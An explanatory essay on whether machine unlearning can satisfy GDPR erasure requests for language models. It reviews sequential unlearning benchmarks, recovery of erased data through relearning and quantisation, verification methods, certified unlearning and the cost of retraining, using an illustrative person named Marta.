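Monthly batches loosen the budget less than the table suggests. The budget allows a loss of 0.43% for a batch of 235 items, the same total as for 235 separate edits at 0.0018% each. Batching helps only if unlearning 235 items together does less damage than unlearning them one by one. There is some reason to expect that, since Xu and colleagues found that removing everything at once had little effect on a model that deteriorated quickly over 25 successive requests. But a loss of 0.43% would lower the MMLU score by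 only 0.28 points, which is within the uncertainty, so the company could not tell from one month's result whether it had kept to its budget.

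## What tests of repeated unlearning have measured

Only experiments can show whether a developer can stay within a budget like 0.0018% per edit. In most published experiments, researchers split the data that a model should forget into several requests and unlearn them one after another. After each request, they check how much of the forgotten material the model can still produce and how well it performs on everything else. The results differ a great deal, partly because the researchers chose different models, data and scoring methods.

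### Four large requests

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that scores unlearning in six ways, included an early test of repeated unlearning. It split 3.3 million tokens of news text into four roughly equal parts and unlearned them as four successive requests, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a retain term. Utility tended to fall significantly with each request, and the paper concluded that current methods were not ready for sequential requests.

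If a short court report takes 800 tokens, each of these requests is as long as a thousand reports, so the test resembles four big monthly batches more than four letters like Marta's.

In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers repeated the four requests and preserved utility much better, both with NPO plus a KL retain term and with their own new method. Their main change was to compute the retain term on a larger set of pretraining text. They also had to choose how long to run each request, because the *MUSE* researchers had not made their stopping rule clear.

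Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence on retain data when they gave competing methods less of it. With a tenth of the data, a model unlearned with SOGD answered 40.1% of questions about world facts correctly after three requests, compared with 82.1% with the full set. With SOPO, the drop was only about five percentage points. A developer that still has its pretraining text is therefore in a better position than *MUSE* suggests, unlike a company that adapted someone else's model and never had that text.

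### Up to ten requests on a 7-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues tested their own method, O³, on LLaMA2-7b. Some of their experiments used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No model contains information about these authors beforehand, so researchers first train a model on the whole set and then try to remove the information about some of them. Gao and colleagues made three unlearning requests, covering 40, 200 and 400 questions.

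Unlearning the first 40 questions with gradient ascent lowered accuracy on world facts from 86.3% to 82.1%, and the second request lowered it to 0%. Adding a retain term delayed the fall to 0% until the third request. O³, which uses an adapter and a detector, still scored 86.1% on world facts after the third request, while its accuracy on questions about the forgotten authors fell from 85.3% to 15.5%.

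A method can also protect utility by hardly forgetting anything. In a test where the model had to sort customers' messages by what the customer wanted, NPO kept utility almost unchanged through three requests. But the model still correctly classified 99.9% of the messages it was supposed to forget, the same as before unlearning.

The longest sequence had ten requests, each to forget two authors. One of the compared methods, PO, trains the model to reply with polite refusals. With PO, accuracy on questions about authors the model should have remembered fell from 81.5% after the first request to 70.2% after the tenth. Forgetting also got worse, as accuracy on rephrased or unseen questions about the authors to be forgotten rose from 25.7% to 63.5%.

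O³ did far better in these tests, but its design raises a scaling problem that ten requests would not expose. Each question must pass through a separate version of the detector for every past request. Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at a modest 5.6%, but they did not test anything near the 610 versions that a developer in the illustrative scenario would need after a year if it made one edit per person.

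Other researchers report good results for their own methods. Wuerkaixi and colleagues say that ALKN, which updates only selected parameters, preserved more than 95% of a model's performance and beat the methods they compared it with on three standard datasets. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* reports that orthogonal NPO balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or plain NPO on a sequence of TOFU requests. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes a way to unlearn copyrighted books sequentially without retain data, and describes it as an initial step towards a better balance.

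### Three hundred requests

Xu and colleagues describe their test of FIT as the first evaluation with as many as 300 requests, where earlier work typically used fewer than ten. They used GPT-4o to generate 600 synthetic items, divided equally between personal information, copyright-style text and harmful content such as rumours. They trained each model on all 600 and then unlearned 300, one item per request, which is much closer than the *MUSE* test to a series of individual erasure requests.

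They also trained a copy of each model on only the 300 items to be kept, and used it as the standard for comparison. A score of 1 on forgetting or utility means the unlearned model matches this copy, and deviations in either direction lower the score. A model that produces gibberish therefore scores badly on forgetting as well as utility. The scores before request 300 are approximate, because the researchers estimated the intermediate standards instead of training a new copy each time.

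On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent collapsed after about 25 requests. At the end of the sequence, the model scored 24.4% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and solved none of the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K. FIT, which lost little on MMLU, also matched the standard at the end on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and scored 57.0 on GSM8K against the standard's 58.8.

Much of FIT's success depends on a component that picks a harsher or gentler loss for each request. When Xu and colleagues disabled it, the GSM8K score after 300 requests was only 14.1.

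Damage sometimes shrank as requests accumulated. A model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term had a utility score of 0.01 after 60 requests and 0.48 after 300, when its MMLU score was 62.2. Presumably the retain term kept training the model on the items it was meant to remember, which gradually repaired it. A company that tested such a model only after the last request would not know that it had been nearly useless for months.

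The results are less comfortable for a larger model, Qwen3-14B. After 300 requests with FIT, it was less than a point below the standard on MMLU, but its GSM8K score was 74.3 against 84.8. ALKN did about as well on GSM8K and slightly better on CommonsenseQA. Spread evenly, FIT's loss on GSM8K is about 0.044% per request:

$$1 - \left(\frac{74.28}{84.84}\right)^{1/300} \approx 0.00044$$

That is about 25 times the budget for 2,820 edits a year. As a rough extrapolation, if the same proportional loss continued, the model would keep about 76% of its GSM8K score after 610 requests and 29% after 2,820. A company that looked only at MMLU would not notice this loss.

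### Five requests, and two methods that fail

Belieni and colleagues reported much worse results for O³ and ALKN after only five requests. They used two small Llama-3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their first test removed ten invented TOFU authors, two per request. The second used RWKU, a benchmark about famous real people whom the model already knows from pretraining, and removed 20 of them, four per request.

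The 3-billion-parameter model started the TOFU test with a utility of 0.667, a combined score for how well it answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. After five requests, its utility had fallen to 0.224 under gradient ascent with a retain term, and to 0.056 under training to say "I don't know". Adding COP, a projection method, raised these final scores to 0.566 and 0.477. COP did best with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, but the final utility of 0.600 was still a tenth below the starting score.

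One measure of forgetting is exact memorisation, the share of tokens in the true answer that the model predicts correctly when given the tokens before them. The score was 99% before unlearning and 71% after SimNPO with COP. Some of the remaining 71% must be ordinary wording that any model would predict, so the score doesn't show how much of the information survived.

O³ kept nearly all of the model's utility on TOFU, but exact memorisation was still 91%. ALKN reduced exact memorisation to 17% but also cut utility to 0.040, so it appeared to forget only because the model was broken. Belieni and colleagues concluded that neither method maintains both forgetting and utility as requests accumulate.

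On RWKU, by contrast, O³ mostly stopped producing the targeted answers but lost nearly 90% of its utility. This is probably because the questions to be forgotten and the questions to be kept were both about famous people, which makes them hard for a detector to tell apart. Xu and colleagues warn that such detectors become much less accurate when the two sets overlap. This matters for a chatbot because a question about Marta's address looks very much like a question about anyone else's.

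On RWKU, the retain term trained the model on questions about 180 people it should still know about, and the utility test reused some of those questions, so most methods ended above the original utility score of 0.497. COP raised final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 with the SimNPO loss. With NPO, it left utility practically unchanged but made the model forget more. With gradient ascent, utility fell to 0.004 after the fourth request and was back at 0.366 after the fifth. Belieni and colleagues ran each setting only once, so it is hard to say how much of such a swing is chance.

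### Why the results for O³ and ALKN conflict

The table compares the set-ups. The percentages are relative to each model's state before unlearning, except those for forgetting, which are the scores after the last request.

| Test | Model and requests | O³ | ALKN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, TOFU | LLaMA2-7b, 5 requests of two invented authors | 99% of accuracy on other authors kept; 17% of forgotten questions still right | not tested |
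| Xu and colleagues, synthetic items | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests of one item | utility score 0.63, forgetting score 0.64 | utility score 0.62, forgetting score 0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues, synthetic items | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests of one item | utility score 0.75, forgetting score 0.86 | utility score 0.71, forgetting score 0.74 |
| Belieni and colleagues, TOFU | Llama-3.2-3B, 5 requests of two invented authors | 96% of utility kept; 91% exact memorisation | 6% of utility kept; 17% exact memorisation |
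| Belieni and colleagues, RWKU | Llama-3.2-3B, 5 requests of four famous people | 12% of utility kept; 45% exact memorisation | 31% of utility kept; 37% exact memorisation |

The two TOFU tests of O³ have almost the same design, yet O³ forgets well in one and hardly at all in the other. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Gao and colleagues let the model answer freely and count an answer as right if its meaning is closer to the true answer than to several false ones. A refusal counts as wrong, and so as forgetting, which favours O³ because it trains its adapter on refusals. The other test measures exact memorisation, which feeds the model the true answer. A model that refuses a direct question may still be able to continue the answer once given its beginning.

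Scoring can't explain everything, however. Belieni and colleagues also measured how much of the true answer's wording appeared when the model answered freely. With O³ on the 3-billion-parameter model, the share stayed between 55% and 63% through the first four requests and fell to 34% only after the fifth. Their model was also less than half the size of LLaMA2-7b, and they had to set up the detector again for it.

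For ALKN, the size of each edit may matter more. Xu and colleagues unlearned one item at a time and report a learning rate of 0.000003, which sets the size of each training step. Belieni and colleagues unlearned 40 questions at a time on TOFU and tried learning rates for ALKN from 0.00001 to 0.0001, 3 to 33 times as high. ALKN might tolerate many small edits but degrade after a few large ones. Nobody has published a test that varies only the size of the edits.

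Every paper that compares O³ or ALKN with other methods also introduces its own method, which comes out ahead. This could happen without bad faith, because researchers know best how to tune the method they designed. In the RWKU test, for example, Belieni and colleagues tried 27 settings for NPO with COP, compared with 9 for O³ and 12 for ALKN. I would trust a developer's own trial of either method more than any row of the table.

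### Models that handle images

Sequential unlearning also damages models that generate or interpret images. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes itself as the first systematic study of repeated unlearning requests to image generators. With popular methods, the models lost knowledge they should have kept and produced degraded images after only a few requests.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, tested chatbots that accept both images and text. They collected 127 real subjects, including films, buildings, animals and well-known people, with 5,105 images and 15,414 question-and-answer pairs. They divided the subjects into four requests and unlearned these in sequence on LLaVA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

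With gradient ascent plus a KL term, the 13-billion-parameter model's utility score on the first request's retain questions was 0.538 after the first request and 0.030 after the second. Plain gradient ascent cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 0.120 after just one request, although the benchmark contains only questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. That drop mainly shows the damage from a single edit, rather than how damage accumulates. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, fell from 0.5 to almost zero after three or four requests.

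Changing the order of the requests or splitting the data into five parts didn't alter the outcome. Updating only the part of the model that processes images, or only the part that processes language, didn't alter it either. Li and colleagues attribute this to the connection between the two parts, because editing either one can disturb it.

The forgetting score is GPT-4o's rating of how well the model refused each question, so a confident wrong answer gets no credit, although a model that had never seen the data would often give one. The standard methods' low forgetting scores therefore don't show that these models still knew the answers, and many of their outputs were nonsense.

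This scoring suits the researchers' own method, LUMoE, which for each erasure request trains a separate adapter to refuse questions. A commercial model, GLM-4V-Plus, reads every question and chooses the adapter. On both LLaVA models, forgetting scores stayed at 0.95 or above and utility at 0.88 or above, and general test scores fell by less than 0.6%. The original weights don't change, so the method suppresses information rather than removing it, and its results depend on the model that chooses the adapter. When two smaller open models made the choice, utility on one of the four tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other.

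When Li and colleagues removed the router and trained refusals into the model itself, it increasingly refused questions it should have answered. Utility on the first task fell from 0.51 to 0.27 over the four requests. Belieni and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained their models to say "I don't know". A company that handled Marta's letter and several hundred others this way might end up with a chatbot that refuses to talk about anyone.

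LUMoE's adapters take up about 170 megabytes each, so storing one for each of 2,820 edits would take roughly 480 gigabytes, which a large company can easily afford. The delay is a bigger problem, because choosing an adapter takes about two seconds and loading it takes another four, even if it is already in memory.

### From these tests to a chatbot

The longest sequence in these tests has 300 requests. In the illustrative scenario, a developer would reach that number in about six months with one edit per person, or in five or six weeks with one per item. None of the experiments comes close to 2,820 edits, the scenario's yearly total at one edit per item. Monthly batches are closer to what researchers have tried, since they would take twelve edits a year and Gao and colleagues made ten. But each of those ten requests covered two people, while a monthly batch would cover about fifty.

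The largest model tested on these sequences has 14 billion parameters, while some openly released models have hundreds of billions. Larger models may hold up better. Gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B's utility score to zero in fewer than 60 requests, whereas Qwen3-14B still scored 0.68 at that point and reached zero between 120 and 180 requests. But the two models differ in more than size, and Belieni and colleagues found the opposite pattern with NPO. After five requests, their 1-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its utility and their 3-billion-parameter model kept 68%. I wouldn't assume that a frontier model is either safer or more fragile.

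The data to be unlearned in these tests also differs from Marta's. Researchers train a model on facts about invented authors shortly before unlearning them, and the models in Belieni and colleagues' TOFU test had memorised the answers almost perfectly. A court report that occurred once among billions of pages is usually memorised much less strongly, and removing it might take a lighter edit. Famous people pose a different problem, since they appear in many places in the training data and the model connects them with many other facts. The tests provide little evidence about obscure people like Marta, who appear on a few real web pages.

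Some features of the experiments probably make unlearning look worse than it would be in a product. Xu and colleagues removed half of the synthetic items they had added, whereas a year of erasure requests would cover a tiny share of a web-scale training set. A developer would also have far more retain data than most researchers use.

Other features of the tests make repeated unlearning look better. Belieni and colleagues chose the settings for each method by comparing the results after the final request, but a developer has to choose its settings before requests arrive, without knowing what people will ask for or how many will ask. On TOFU, the choice also relied on a reference model trained without data on the forgotten authors, which a developer would have only if it had already paid for retraining.

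The utility tests are also narrow. They mostly ask short questions with known answers about general knowledge, everyday reasoning or school mathematics. Developers also need to know whether their models can still write software, work through long documents and use other programs. Qwen3-14B's GSM8K score fell by more than ten points while its MMLU score hardly changed, so an untested ability could well deteriorate first.

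A developer could run a more relevant test by adding invented people to a small share of its training text, some on one page and some on forty, and then unlearning them from a copy of the finished model at the rate it expects real erasure requests. Simulating a year of requests on a large model would be expensive. But Xu and colleagues ran FIT on their models with a single graphics processor, so any company that trains its own models should be able to afford the test on a small version of its model.

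## Whether unlearning removes the data, and how to check

Most tests of repeated unlearning check only a model's answers, so they can't show whether the data was removed or just suppressed. A chatbot that has stopped giving out someone's address may still hold it in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that separates the two cases. Suppose Marta's house number was 14. Now imagine that it had been 41, and that the company had trained and unlearned in exactly the same way. If unlearning removed the number, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $Y$ for the house number, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

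$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Measuring it directly would take many training runs with different house numbers, so researchers instead try to bring the forgotten information back. If they succeed, it was still there.

### Facts that return after further training

Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and split them into five groups. They unlearned all five, trained the model again on four of them and tested it on the fifth. Correct answers about the fifth group had to come from information left in the weights. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and counted only unlearning that lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the further training restored at least 88% of the original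 accuracy with each of the three unlearning methods.

Their results also suggest that facts taught to a model shortly before the test are easier to remove permanently. Most of the experiments on long sequences of requests used such facts, so they probably overstate how well unlearning would work on Marta's pages, which were in the pretraining data.

Further training can restore unlearned information even when the new training data leaves it out. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a small model unlearn ten fictional authors, then trained it on questions and answers about them that omitted one book by each. When asked about one author's books, the model had originally named "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning it gave a false title, "Tensor Law", and after the further training it named "Le Petit Sultan" again. Such attempts succeeded more than 70% of the time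 when the unlearning was light, and less often as it went deeper. A company that wants to keep its model useful has good reason to keep the unlearning light.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that whether later training restores unlearned information depends more on the form of the sentences than on their subject. They made a model forget the full names of ten invented authors, then trained it either on other facts about those ten or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the name questions restored the forgotten names within a few steps, while the other facts restored none. In a test with Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much as text about the novels.

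When the company next trains its chatbot on fresh web text, that text will include thousands of other people's directory entries, laid out just like Marta's. If the result carries over from invented authors to real directory pages, this routine update could accidentally bring her address back. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses the return of forgotten material and also speeds up forgetting.

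### Facts that return after compression

Developers often compress a finished model through quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits and involves no training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied it to models that had unlearned news articles or Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that protected utility retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

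The cause is rounding. With $N$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

so $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 0.5. The rounded value changes only if the weight crosses the boundary between two permitted values, which happens about 2% of the time at 4 bits and 32% of the time at 8 bits. At 4 bits, then, the edited model and the original round to nearly the same weights. Compression to 8 bits made little difference in the experiments.

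Unlearning by plain gradient ascent appeared to survive compression, but only because it had already destroyed the model. More careful methods fail because they change the weights so little. In the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the learning rate for unlearning is at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. A developer that keeps each edit tiny to limit the loss of utility is making the kind of change that compression wipes out when it rounds the weights.

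Their remedy takes larger training steps but edits only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. Combined with gradient ascent and a retain term, it cut the model's word-for-word recall of the novels after compression from 17.9 to 0. It also cut the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, from 35.1 to 0.2. The results depended heavily on the chosen settings.

### Methods that claim to resist recovery

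Several papers from 2026 report better results. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, concentrate the weight changes in a small adapter so that the changes are large enough to survive 4-bit rounding. But the frozen weights still hold the data, and Xu and colleagues warn that such adapters may make erased knowledge easier to reactivate. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of erased knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, but some loss of utility at 4 bits.

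Xu and colleagues tried to recover what their method, FIT, had removed from Llama-3-8B. FIT kept the best forgetting score after 4-bit compression and after further training on a mixture of retained and unrelated text. After training on only one of these kinds of text, its score was competitive but not always the best. The researchers did not train on any of the forgotten data, reasoning that an attacker would not have it.

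In *RepSelect* (2026), compressing the model and training it further on harmless data raised the probability of the forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. However, the study also included stronger attacks, and the forgotten material was hazardous knowledge rather than personal data. FIT tested unlearning on invented items that the model had only recently been taught. These results make me less pessimistic about unlearning in general than the 2024 papers did, but they are weak evidence about an address that a model learned from forty web pages in pretraining.

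### Asking the chatbot

The cheapest check is to ask the chatbot about Marta many times. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of producing the address, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the company asks 3,000 times and never sees the address, it can be 95% confident that the chance of seeing it is below about 0.1% per attempt, but only for the question it asked. Earlier studies cited by Yoon and colleagues got forgotten information out of models by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents, notes that evaluations of weight-editing methods generally rely on such question-and-answer tests as sufficient evidence of what the model still knows.

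A developer could also pass these tests without unlearning anything. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that several output-based criteria can indicate successful unlearning when nobody has changed the model. An authority that can only chat with the model therefore can't tell whether the developer edited it or filtered its answers. The paper argues for evidence from inside the model that relates to the requested data rather than to general drift, covers several stages of the model's processing, and suits the particular model and request. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also compares a model's internal representations before and after an edit, because a model's answers can change while it keeps the information. Only the developer, or an authority with the power to demand access, can run such checks.

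### Probabilities and membership tests

For a closer check, a developer can repeat the matched comparison between Marta's real address and invented ones after the edit. If the real address still scores far above the others, the edit has failed. If it scores about the same, the edit may have worked, or it may have only hidden the address, which further training could bring back. A score far below the invented addresses is also a problem, because an address that scores unusually low is probably the real one.

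To check unlearning across many records, researchers can use membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. They usually report the AUC, which here is the chance that the test ranks a random forgotten record above a random record the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test can't tell the two groups apart, and many papers treat a value near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting.

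Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this assumption on models that had never trained on the forgotten records. They trained two small models further on 1,000 documents, then repeated the training from the same starting point without 200 of them. The retrained models should have had an AUC close to 0.5. On one dataset of books it was as low as 0.122, so a perfect deletion would have failed under the usual reading. For one of the models, this appears to be because the "unseen" books came from a different population. When they replaced those books with unused ones from the same pool as the forgotten books, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

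They then set three conditions for a successful edit:

- the AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55;
- the model's error on the forgotten records must rise by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, while its error on retained records moves by no more than a fifth of that amount;
- perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, must not rise by more than 10% on retained or held-out text.

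On the dataset and model where the membership test was valid, no configuration of the three unlearning methods tested met all three criteria. Some badly damaged models would have passed a test based only on the AUC.

The results can also depend on which version of the model the company tests, so a company that offers a compressed chatbot has to test the compressed version. One score in the compression study compares the model's AUC with that of a retrained model, so zero is ideal. For one method on news articles, the score was 87.1 after unlearning and −99.1 after 4-bit compression, almost the same as the original model's −99.8. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which examined 150 unlearned models with 20 measures, found that compression lowered some common scores for many models.

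### Comparing with a retrained model

The most informative comparison is with a model trained from scratch without Marta's pages, because it shows how such a model would score her address. That score can only be assumed in the other checks. But a company that could retrain for each request would not need unlearning, since it could release the retrained model. A single retrained model would not be conclusive either, because chance in training also affects its answers.

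As a compromise, Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining a limited number of times to check that the test works, then using the test on edits that take less compute. This is practical when a company has further trained an existing model on its own documents, as a bank might with customer letters. It does not help with pretraining on web text, and they say their evidence and thresholds do not extend to it.

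### Checks that expose people

Someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may learn whose data the company removed. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, earlier work has reconstructed deleted training data by comparing the two versions, and both exact and approximate unlearning are vulnerable to this. If the company publishes its weights, anyone can keep the old version and compare it with the new one.

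Rarity gives some protection against a blind search. If a fraction $\pi$ of records has been deleted, and a detector catches a share $t$ of them while wrongly flagging a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If there is one deleted record for every hundred others, and a detector catches 80% of the deleted records but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 14% of the records it flags would be deleted ones. This does little to protect Marta if an employer already suspects that she has something to hide.

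*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to give users evidence of deletion without this exposure. None of the eleven existing methods it examined did well on all four of forgetting, utility, resistance to membership inference and auditability. A method is auditable if comparing the original and edited models clearly separates the forgotten records from the rest. The paper proposes training a clear signal of this kind into the model, which authorised auditors could detect but ordinary users could not. This would show Marta that the company had acted on her pages, but I doubt it would show that the address was gone, because the developer adds the signal deliberately and a model could carry it and still hold the data.

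### Certified unlearning

All these checks can reveal a failure, but passing them proves little. Certified unlearning aims for a mathematical guarantee instead. A method $U$ is certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\big[U(A(D), D_f) \in S\big] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big[A(D \setminus D_f) \in S\big] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the forget set, while $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. Nobody could then reliably tell the edited model from a retrained one, whatever test they used. The bound has the same form as differential privacy, but it concerns only the records that people ask to delete.

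For a simple model such as logistic regression, engineers can estimate what the weights would have been without a record, adjust them to match, and add random noise to hide the remaining error. Each deletion adds to the error, so more deletions need more noise, and eventually the noise makes the model too inaccurate to use. A method's deletion capacity is the number of records it can delete before accuracy falls below a fixed limit.

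*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) proves that, for $n$ records and $d$ weights, deletion capacity can reach the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. Differential privacy alone guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, a billion pages and 8 billion weights would give about 3.3 million deletions by the first formula and 11,000 by the second. Either would comfortably cover 2,820 requests a year.

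The proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, where training always heads for the same lowest level. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the formulas don't apply to it. The estimate of where the weights would have ended up also traditionally uses a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for 8 billion weights.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2025 method, Rewind-to-Delete, that offers certificates for non-convex functions. The method returns to an earlier point in training and continues on the remaining data, which for a large language model would require much of the computation needed for retraining. Bogen and colleagues add that guarantees may not hold when a real system departs from the proof's assumptions. Even a valid certificate would cover only the documents in the forget set, not any pages the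 company had missed.

### What a regulator could accept

The EDPB's advice to verify and demonstrate each erasure is hard to follow for an edited language model, because no test can prove that the data are gone. A developer could still put together a credible file. It would list the pages the developer found and deleted. For every version of the model on offer, it would compare the probability the model assigns to Marta's address with those it assigns to invented ones, before and after the edit. It would also record what happened when engineers trained a copy of the edited model on other people's directory entries. An authority could reasonably treat a clean file as evidence of serious effort. If the address came back in any of these tests, that would prove the edit had failed.

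Bogen and colleagues think policymakers expect too much of unlearning. In their view, whether a method is suitable depends on why the person wants the data gone. If Marta objects to the company having used her pages without a proper basis, removing them from training addresses her complaint, but suppressing outputs doesn't. If she is worried about what employers will read, removal may not be enough. A model might infer someone's health from similar people's records and details a user types in, even if it never trained on that person's own records.

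In 2024 they doubted that the technology would improve much soon, and asked judges and regulators to define reasonable best efforts. A company that removed the training data and suppressed related outputs would then not face massive fines if something similar still appeared. Its efforts could be measured by how hard the information is to extract.

Part of this argument is weaker for erasure requests. Many of their examples are ideas without clear boundaries, such as Spiderman, whose image a model can piece together from photographs of people in costume. Marta's old address is a specific string that engineers can list and test for. Article 17 also requires the company to erase the data it holds, not to ensure that no model could ever produce the same facts, so the gap between removal and suppression matters less for erasure than for copyright or safety. Their forecast has held up only in part.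 Some methods now survive hundreds of requests and resist common ways of recovering the data, which few could do in 2024, yet none of the methods tested in Gulati and Wunder's audit two years later passed.

A best-efforts standard also faces a legal difficulty, because Article 17 makes no exception for effort. A company's efforts are easier to consider when choosing a sanction than when deciding whether it has complied.

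### Which documents to forget

Before unlearning can begin, the developer has to decide what belongs in the forget set. A web-scale training set isn't organised by person, as a customer database is. A search for Marta's name would miss a report that calls her "a 34-year-old shop assistant" and would find pages about other women with the same name. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for photographs. If someone asks a company to remove images of them, the company has to decide whether that covers family portraits or a street scene with the person in the background.

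A company that adapted another developer's model may have no training data to search. It would have to work from the model's outputs or from pages that Marta sends. Even a developer that has the training data can't infer from them what the model memorised, as Grasshoff and colleagues stress. An edit that works on one model may also fail on another trained on the same text. Engineers can plant invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and test whether they leak. This measures how prone the model is to leak in general, but not whether it has memorised Marta's data.

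### Requests meant to do harm

Xu and colleagues include malicious requests in their threat model, such as an attacker sending so many that the accumulated edits make the model collapse. This resembles a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic. But while a website recovers when the traffic stops, the model stays damaged until the company restores an older copy. Doing so also brings back the data of everyone whose erasure request the company honoured after that copy was saved.

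A developer can build the forget set from its own training data rather than from text the requester supplies, since an attacker could choose passages whose removal does the most harm. Before editing the model, it can test whether the model has memorised any of the data, and it can group requests so that no single one triggers a change. The GDPR lets a controller ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about a requester's identity, which helps against a rival who impersonates a politician or competitor to have their data erased.

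These precautions do not stop an organised campaign by real people with valid claims. Their requests degrade the model equally whether they want to regain their privacy or make the chatbot fail.

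## Retraining without the data

If a company cannot prove that an edit removed Marta's address, it can retrain the model without her pages. The new weights start from random numbers and training never uses her pages, so the weights hold nothing from those pages that a later attack could recover. Showing which documents the company trained on is also simpler than proving what billions of weights no longer contain. Retraining also removes the accumulated damage from earlier edits.

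Grasshoff and colleagues report that most experts consider retraining the method that best satisfies the GDPR. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, likewise calls retraining the most effective technique in its updated guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), but says that not every request justifies it. In its 2024 text, the CNIL looked mainly at sensitivity and possible harm. It now also considers the computing power, staff and money that retraining requires, and its environmental impact.

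The CNIL accepts in principle, for example, that a company may refuse on grounds of cost when a public figure wants to disappear from a general language model. But if an insurance model outputs details of how a customer's claim was settled, the company must in principle propose a solution. Marta falls somewhere between these examples, since she has no public role but her case involves a general language model. The CNIL adds that if the techniques improve, companies may have to accept requests they can now refuse.

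### What the company has to repeat

The engineers first have to find every copy of Marta's data. The CNIL acknowledges that a very large web dataset is hard to search by keyword, and suggests asking people for the URLs of the pages concerned and keeping an index of every page collected. Marta may know of only ten of the forty directories. Once the engineers have the text of those ten, they can search for the street and house number to find the other thirty. They also have to check the cleaned and reformatted versions of the dataset, and any smaller sets drawn from it for later training. An exclusion list then keeps the next web crawl from collecting the pages again.

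None of this is possible if the company no longer has its training data. The CNIL does not require a controller to keep a dataset solely for later retraining if the controller cannot identify people in it. A company that deleted its text to protect privacy may therefore have a model that it can only replace with one trained on newly collected data.

After pretraining, the company has to repeat the later stages, which teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Engineers can't copy the effects of those stages from the old model, because the stages adjusted that model's particular weights. They also have to rerun the safety tests, since two training runs on nearly identical data can produce models that behave differently.

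Customers also need time to switch models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and advises customers to test their software on a replacement well before the retirement date, according to its *Model deprecations*. A chatbot company that gave the same notice would use two of the maximum three months the GDPR allows for an erasure request.

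### What a run costs

Suppose a training run takes $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The run then needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3{,}600} \approx 6.9\times10^{7}$$

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million. The chip speed and the price are round assumptions, and the cost changes in proportion to the price and in inverse proportion to the speed.

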